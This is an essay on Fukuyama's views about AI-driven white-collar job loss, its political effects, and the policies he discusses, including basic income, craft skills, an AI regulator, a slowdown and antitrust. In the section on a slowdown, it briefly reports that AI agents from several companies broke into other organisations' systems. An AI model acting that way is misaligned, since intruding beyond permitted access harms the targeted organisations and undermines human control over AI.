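The best-known evidence on automation and voting concerns factories. In a 2021 paper, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because a man whom a robot pushed out of a car plant might now work as a security guard, they estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread. They then measured each person's exposure to automation by combining how easily machines could do those occupations with how fast the country was installing robots. People with more exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers allowed for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. In *They Think Ai Requires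 Fascism to Work*, Bean (2026) cites the paper as a warning about AI.

This is better evidence than a comparison of regions, since places with many robots differ from other places in many other ways. It also limits what the internet can explain, because voters in the same country in the same year had much the same internet, yet those more exposed to automation leaned further towards the radical right. Automation therefore helps to explain which voters turned to populism, though the internet may explain why it grew when it did.

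It is much less clear that the result applies to office workers. Fukuyama noted in 2013 that, in surveys by Pew and the World Values Survey, more educated people tend to value democracy more and to be more tolerant of other ways of life. If they learned those values at university, they would probably keep them after losing a job. But if they are tolerant mainly because their lives have been secure, they could become less tolerant quite quickly. We can't tell which explanation is right from a study of industrial robots, which mostly replaced people without degrees.

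Geography may matter as well. When a plant closes in a factory town, shops and schools suffer too, and everyone who stays can see the decline. Office workers are more likely to live in large cities with many kinds of employer. Free Systems describes AI use as strikingly concentrated, with about half of American use of Anthropic's Claude in five states that have 38 percent of the working-age population. But use per person in those states is only about 1.6 times that in the other states, so these figures don't suggest that white-collar job losses would devastate particular places as plant closures did steel towns.

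People could also direct their anger at a different target. Politicians were able to blame the loss of factory work on China or immigrants, whom the radical right could easily campaign against. With AI, the people responsible are American billionaires who have publicly said that their products will replace workers. Free Systems quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who observes that anti-elite feeling is already turning into "anger at AI billionaires". That anger would suit a left-wing populist at least as well as a right-wing one.

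Unemployment alone doesn't determine the direction politics takes. Bean points out that the Nazi vote rose from 2 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in 1932, as German unemployment reached 24 percent. American unemployment reached almost the same level, but Americans elected Roosevelt.

Displacement could still change the votes of many more people than it puts out of work. According to Free Systems, recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional percentage point of unemployment. If unemployment rose by two points and only the newly unemployed changed sides, nearly all of them would have to be former supporters of that party, which isn't plausible. Many of the people who switch must therefore still have jobs. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg explain this by arguing that voters judge the economy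 by how people like themselves are doing. An electrician whose daughter can't find work after university might turn against the government even if his own business is thriving.

This hasn't happened yet. When a Fox News poll in April 2026 asked Americans to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent named AI. Free Systems predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI for it, but admits the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates it relies on come from ordinary recessions, in which output falls along with employment.

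Economic anger can also hurt populists. After the Democrats' large victory in the November 2026 midterms, Fukuyama told Dalmia (2026), in *End of History Doesn’t Mean Civil Rights Gains Can’t Be Lost*, that inflation, tariffs and the war were the core reasons many former Trump voters had switched sides. If white-collar layoffs worked the same way, they would first hurt whichever party held the presidency, populist or not.

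## Which policies does he discuss, and would they replace what work provides?

Fukuyama has rejected a universal basic income, praised countries that honour manual skill, and called for an AI regulator and a negotiated slowdown. He also approves of the antitrust campaigns of a century ago. He hasn't presented these views as a plan for people who lose their jobs to AI, and only some of the policies would help those people.

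### Basic income

In his column on superintelligence, Fukuyama mentioned universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement, only once. He was describing a forecast he went on to doubt, in which AI makes economies grow so fast that material deprivation disappears and governments subsidise people who have lost their livelihoods to it. A basic income would be harder to afford if growth were slower. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's GDP.

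But his main objection to basic income is about pride, not cost. When Walker described a fully automated economy to him in 2025, Fukuyama replied that basic income "will never take off". He said people are proud of being workers and see their salary as a measure of their use to society, so money they get just for existing doesn't make them feel good. He was applying to AI his argument from *Identity*, where he wrote, "Someone paid for doing nothing has no basis for pride" (quoted by AdamSmithWorks).

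Polling gives his prediction some support. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, cites a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. In it, 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, while 17 percent preferred direct income support. Pride may not be the reason, since people may expect a good job to pay more than a benefit.

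The argument about pride is also weaker against a universal payment than against ordinary welfare. If everyone gets the money, including people with jobs, taking it doesn't mark anyone as a failure. Shareholders also receive money without working for it, and few seem ashamed. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, reports with disapproval that some politicians now propose an "AI dividend" that would give every American an equal stake in the technology. One model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a share each year. People who think of themselves as part-owners could accept such a payment without feeling like charity cases. But Fukuyama thinks a job gives people regular evidence that others need what they do, and the payment would not provide that.

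In the AdamSmithWorks essay, Thomas Koenig concluded from Fukuyama's argument that governments should subsidise wages instead, for example by expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the incomes of low-paid American workers. That would help an accountant who had to take a worse-paid job, but not one who couldn't find a job.

### Can people without jobs keep their standing?

Matt Bruenig, a columnist at The Argument, thinks people overcomplicate the problem of AI unemployment. Americans already move from a job into joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Children, old people and full-time carers don't earn wages either. His editor, John Thomason, points out in an introduction that most Americans have no job at any given time. Bruenig argues that welfare states already know how to support such people, through unemployment benefits, child allowances, and health care and education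 that don't depend on employment. More productive technology makes this support easier to pay for.

This is a convincing answer to the loss of income. It is a weaker answer to Fukuyama, because most of the people Bruenig counts have a standing that a displaced worker lacks. Retired people can regard a pension as earned, and American Social Security calculates it from their past wages. Carers have someone who depends on them every day, although many feel that society undervalues care, and Fukuyama himself has said that paid work allowed women to live independently. Nobody expects a child to have a job. A 45-year-old claims adjuster whose employer has replaced her with software cannot give her neighbours a comparable reason for not working.

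There is good evidence that such explanations matter. In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went from long-term unemployment into retirement. They became considerably more satisfied with their lives, even though they still weren't working. People who retired from a job showed little change. Fukuyama seems to be right that unemployment hurts people's standing as well as their finances. But the unemployed Germans recovered because nobody expected them to work any more, not because they found work, so a job can't be the only source of standing.

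It may therefore be possible to change those expectations. In a working paper, Korinek and Megan Juelfs (2022) accept that governments may have reason to encourage work if it supports social connections or political stability. In the long run, however, they think society would do better to develop other ways of providing these benefits. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a paper from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, adds that the link between work and meaning varies greatly among workers and over time, and is much less clear than people suppose. This counts against Fukuyama's description of his view as "pretty universal".

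Expectations probably change slowly, though, and they may not change at all if only some people lose their jobs. Being out of work would be normal if AI replaced nearly everyone, but if it replaced one worker in ten, the other nine might well think that the tenth should try harder. So the loss of standing could be worst at the moderate levels of unemployment that seem most likely in the next few years.

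Walker asked whether people without work might live like the landed gentry, who filled their days with projects and didn't need to earn. Walker himself noted that the gentry already had recognition as masters. Fukuyama said "maybe", then rejected the premise again, because he doesn't expect people to stop doing useful work. Earlier in the conversation, he had mentioned one existing substitute, video games, which he said give people an outlet for thymos (their desire for recognition) in artificial worlds with no real consequences. But he thinks many Americans already live in an online fantasy where they have as many lives as they want and never suffer for taking risks, and he counts this among the problems of American politics.

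### The kitchen table and the machinist

Fukuyama is more positive about working with one's hands. In his conversation with Mounk, he said that an intellectual produces only words and rarely finds out what effect they had. But he built a kitchen table about thirty years ago, and his family still uses it every day.

He praised Japan and Germany for keeping mechanical skills much longer than the United States did. He said Japan honours perhaps a hundred people as Living National Treasures, including machinists who can make complex parts with great precision. He seems to have confused two awards. The Living National Treasures are performers and traditional craftspeople, while Japan's labour ministry honours machinists and other skilled workers, about 150 a year, as "contemporary master craftsmen". Both awards go to people who are better than almost everyone else at what they do. They satisfy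 what Fukuyama calls megalothymia, the desire to be recognised as superior, but can't do much for millions of people who want to be recognised as equals.

Germany is the more useful example because ordinary workers there have some power over what happens to their jobs. Fukuyama said only that such countries have "arranged things" so that they can afford to preserve these skills. Logos' *Frances Fukuyama, Identity*, a critical review of *Identity*, describes part of the arrangement, in which German employees elect works councils that have a say in job design, hiring, firing, transfers and retraining. American workers have no such rights, and office workers are in an especially weak position. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized.

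A displaced office worker might follow Fukuyama's example by learning a trade. The Brookings report describes a national shortage of skilled tradespeople and nurses, and a former paralegal who became an electrician would see the results of her work every day. But an apprenticeship takes four or five years, which is a long time for a 50-year-old with a mortgage, and wages in the trades would probably fall if very large numbers of people retrained. Fukuyama learned furniture-making while he had a job at the State Department, so he never had to sell what he made. He also declined to give his hobbies any philosophical significance when Mounk invited him to.

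He does claim that they give people autonomy. He dislikes depending on large technology companies, and has complained that Apple deliberately makes its computers hard to open. He fears that AI could produce a generation who "don't know how to do anything" without it, much as young people who grew up with GPS often can't read a map. To show why this matters, he cites Ukraine, which had to improvise drones and command systems after Russia invaded in 2022. But few office workers will face anything like that, and most people manage well without reading maps.

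His account of outsourcing offers a better reason to worry. Fukuyama blames economists for treating the move of manufacturing to Asia only as a matter of efficiency. They missed how closely high-level skills, such as designing a computer, depend on the lower-level skills used to make it. Something similar could happen in offices, though he didn't say so. Junior lawyers learn to judge a contract by reading hundreds of dull ones. If a firm gives that reading to AI, it saves money now but may have nobody fit to be a senior partner in fifteen years. This would give employers their own reason to keep training people, but each firm could hope to hire people its competitors had paid to train.

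### A regulator and a slowdown

In 2026 Fukuyama published a column in Persuasion, *We Need an AI Regulator*, and in September he wrote that a negotiated slowdown in AI was increasingly necessary. Neither proposal is mainly a jobs policy. He has warned most directly that people will give machines too much power. A podcast episode based on another of his posts, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, deals with AI's threat to human survival and is subtitled "We are going to delegate too much authority to machines". He had told Walker that the big issue would be whether to let machines make life-and-death decisions, and that he suspected people would eventually do so. When he discussed job losses with Mounk a month before the September column, he connected them with concentrated wealth and brought up antitrust as the remedy.

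Fukuyama has long written about delegation, and his work on it suggests what kind of regulator might succeed. He argues that officials' authority should depend on their ability. He told Walker that the Federal Reserve can have wide discretion because economists with doctorates run it, while airport security screeners need simple rules. He thinks most American agencies have too many rules and too little room for judgement. By this reasoning, an AI regulator with wide discretion would need staff who understand the models very well, but the companies it regulates could offer them far higher salaries.

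In the comments on the regulator column, one reader feared that licensing models in advance would push democracies towards authoritarian methods. Another doubted that a government so close to technology billionaires would regulate them in the public interest. The second objection is hard for Fukuyama to dismiss because he rates the American state poorly.

Fukuyama called for a slowdown when parts of the industry were asking for the same thing. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among those calling for a more moderate pace. In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration refused to slow down,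 arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". Fukuyama had argued in 1992 that military competition forces states to keep up with new technology, so it makes sense that he wants a slowdown by agreement.

A slowdown in AI development would help workers less than they might expect, because firms could still replace people with existing models, and many have barely started doing so. But it would delay more capable models and give schools and legislatures a few more years to adapt. Fukuyama expects such institutions to lag further behind AI than they did behind earlier technologies, so the extra time is probably the best argument he could make for a slowdown on workers' behalf.

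### Antitrust

Fukuyama told Mounk that breaking up the great trusts had been "an important move", but he doubts that future governments will be strong enough to repeat it. He was already looking for alternatives in 2020 with the Stanford group he led on digital platforms. The group feared that if the government broke up Facebook, one piece would soon grow to replace it, because people want to be on the network everyone else uses. It proposed "middleware", independent software that would let users choose who filters what they see. Middleware was meant to weaken the platforms' control over political speech, and it has no obvious equivalent for jobs.

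Bruenig doubts that the monopoly will appear. He counted 650 models on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between them, and many are free to download. He expects this competition to keep prices down. If it doesn't, he would use targeted corporate taxes and more public ownership.

Antitrust could even speed up the loss of jobs. Suppose a company pays a clerk $50,000 a year, and a monopolist charges $60,000 for software that does the same work. The company keeps the clerk. If the government breaks up the monopoly and competition lowers the price to $10,000, the company has a strong reason to let her go. Antitrust would still protect democracy from the concentrated power that Fukuyama fears and spread the gains more widely, but the clerk would need help from some other policy.

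### The missing labour policies

The Brookings report sorts the possible responses into four groups, which makes the gaps in Fukuyama's list easy to see.

| Strategy | Aim | Fukuyama's nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs without discouraging AI in general | A slowdown of AI itself |
| Steers | Influence the choices of employers and workers, and improve jobs | Praise for Japan and Germany, but no programme |
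| Buffers | Limit the harm from lost income and long joblessness | Rejects basic income |
| Shifts | Rethink paid work, the working week and who owns the gains | Called for redistribution in 2012, before modern AI |

Most of the policies he leaves out are fairly ordinary. Brookings discusses rules that keep a human in the loop, a right to retraining, funded apprenticeships, and more generous unemployment insurance for white-collar workers, who have higher salaries to replace. It also mentions the "robot tax" that Bill Gates suggested nearly a decade ago to slow automation and pay for retraining.

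The omission is odd because Fukuyama once criticised others for it. The Stranger's *Francis Fukuyama Is Wrong Again About Identity Politics* quotes his complaint in *Identity* that progressives had "no ambitious strategies" for job losses that automation might cause. The reviewer replied that Hillary Clinton had almost run on a basic income in 2016. That wouldn't have satisfied Fukuyama, but he hasn't offered an ambitious strategy either.

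Other people have developed the policy that his theory seems to call for. Sperling, a veteran of Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, wants full employment as the goal, and criticises Silicon Valley for promoting basic income as a way to live with permanent joblessness instead of preventing it. Democracy's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* proposes steering AI towards uses that make jobs better, and creating new jobs where it destroys old ones. The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs* (2026) calls for a mass employment programme and argues that AI can pay for it.

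Fukuyama would have reasons to like such a programme. He spoke admiringly to Mounk about the 1930s, when ambitious young people wanted to work for the Roosevelt administration, bring electricity to the upper South or help build the Hoover Dam. He regrets that Americans now leave large projects to private companies. A government that hired displaced office workers to clear court backlogs, tutor children or process building permits would give those workers a wage and a public role.

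Whether it also gave them pride would depend on the work. *Identity* ties recognition to doing something "socially valuable", and people can tell when a job exists only to keep somebody busy. Tutoring might count as valuable even if software could teach the same lesson, because many parents want a person to know their child. Processing permits probably wouldn't if the clerk and the applicants knew a machine could do it in seconds.
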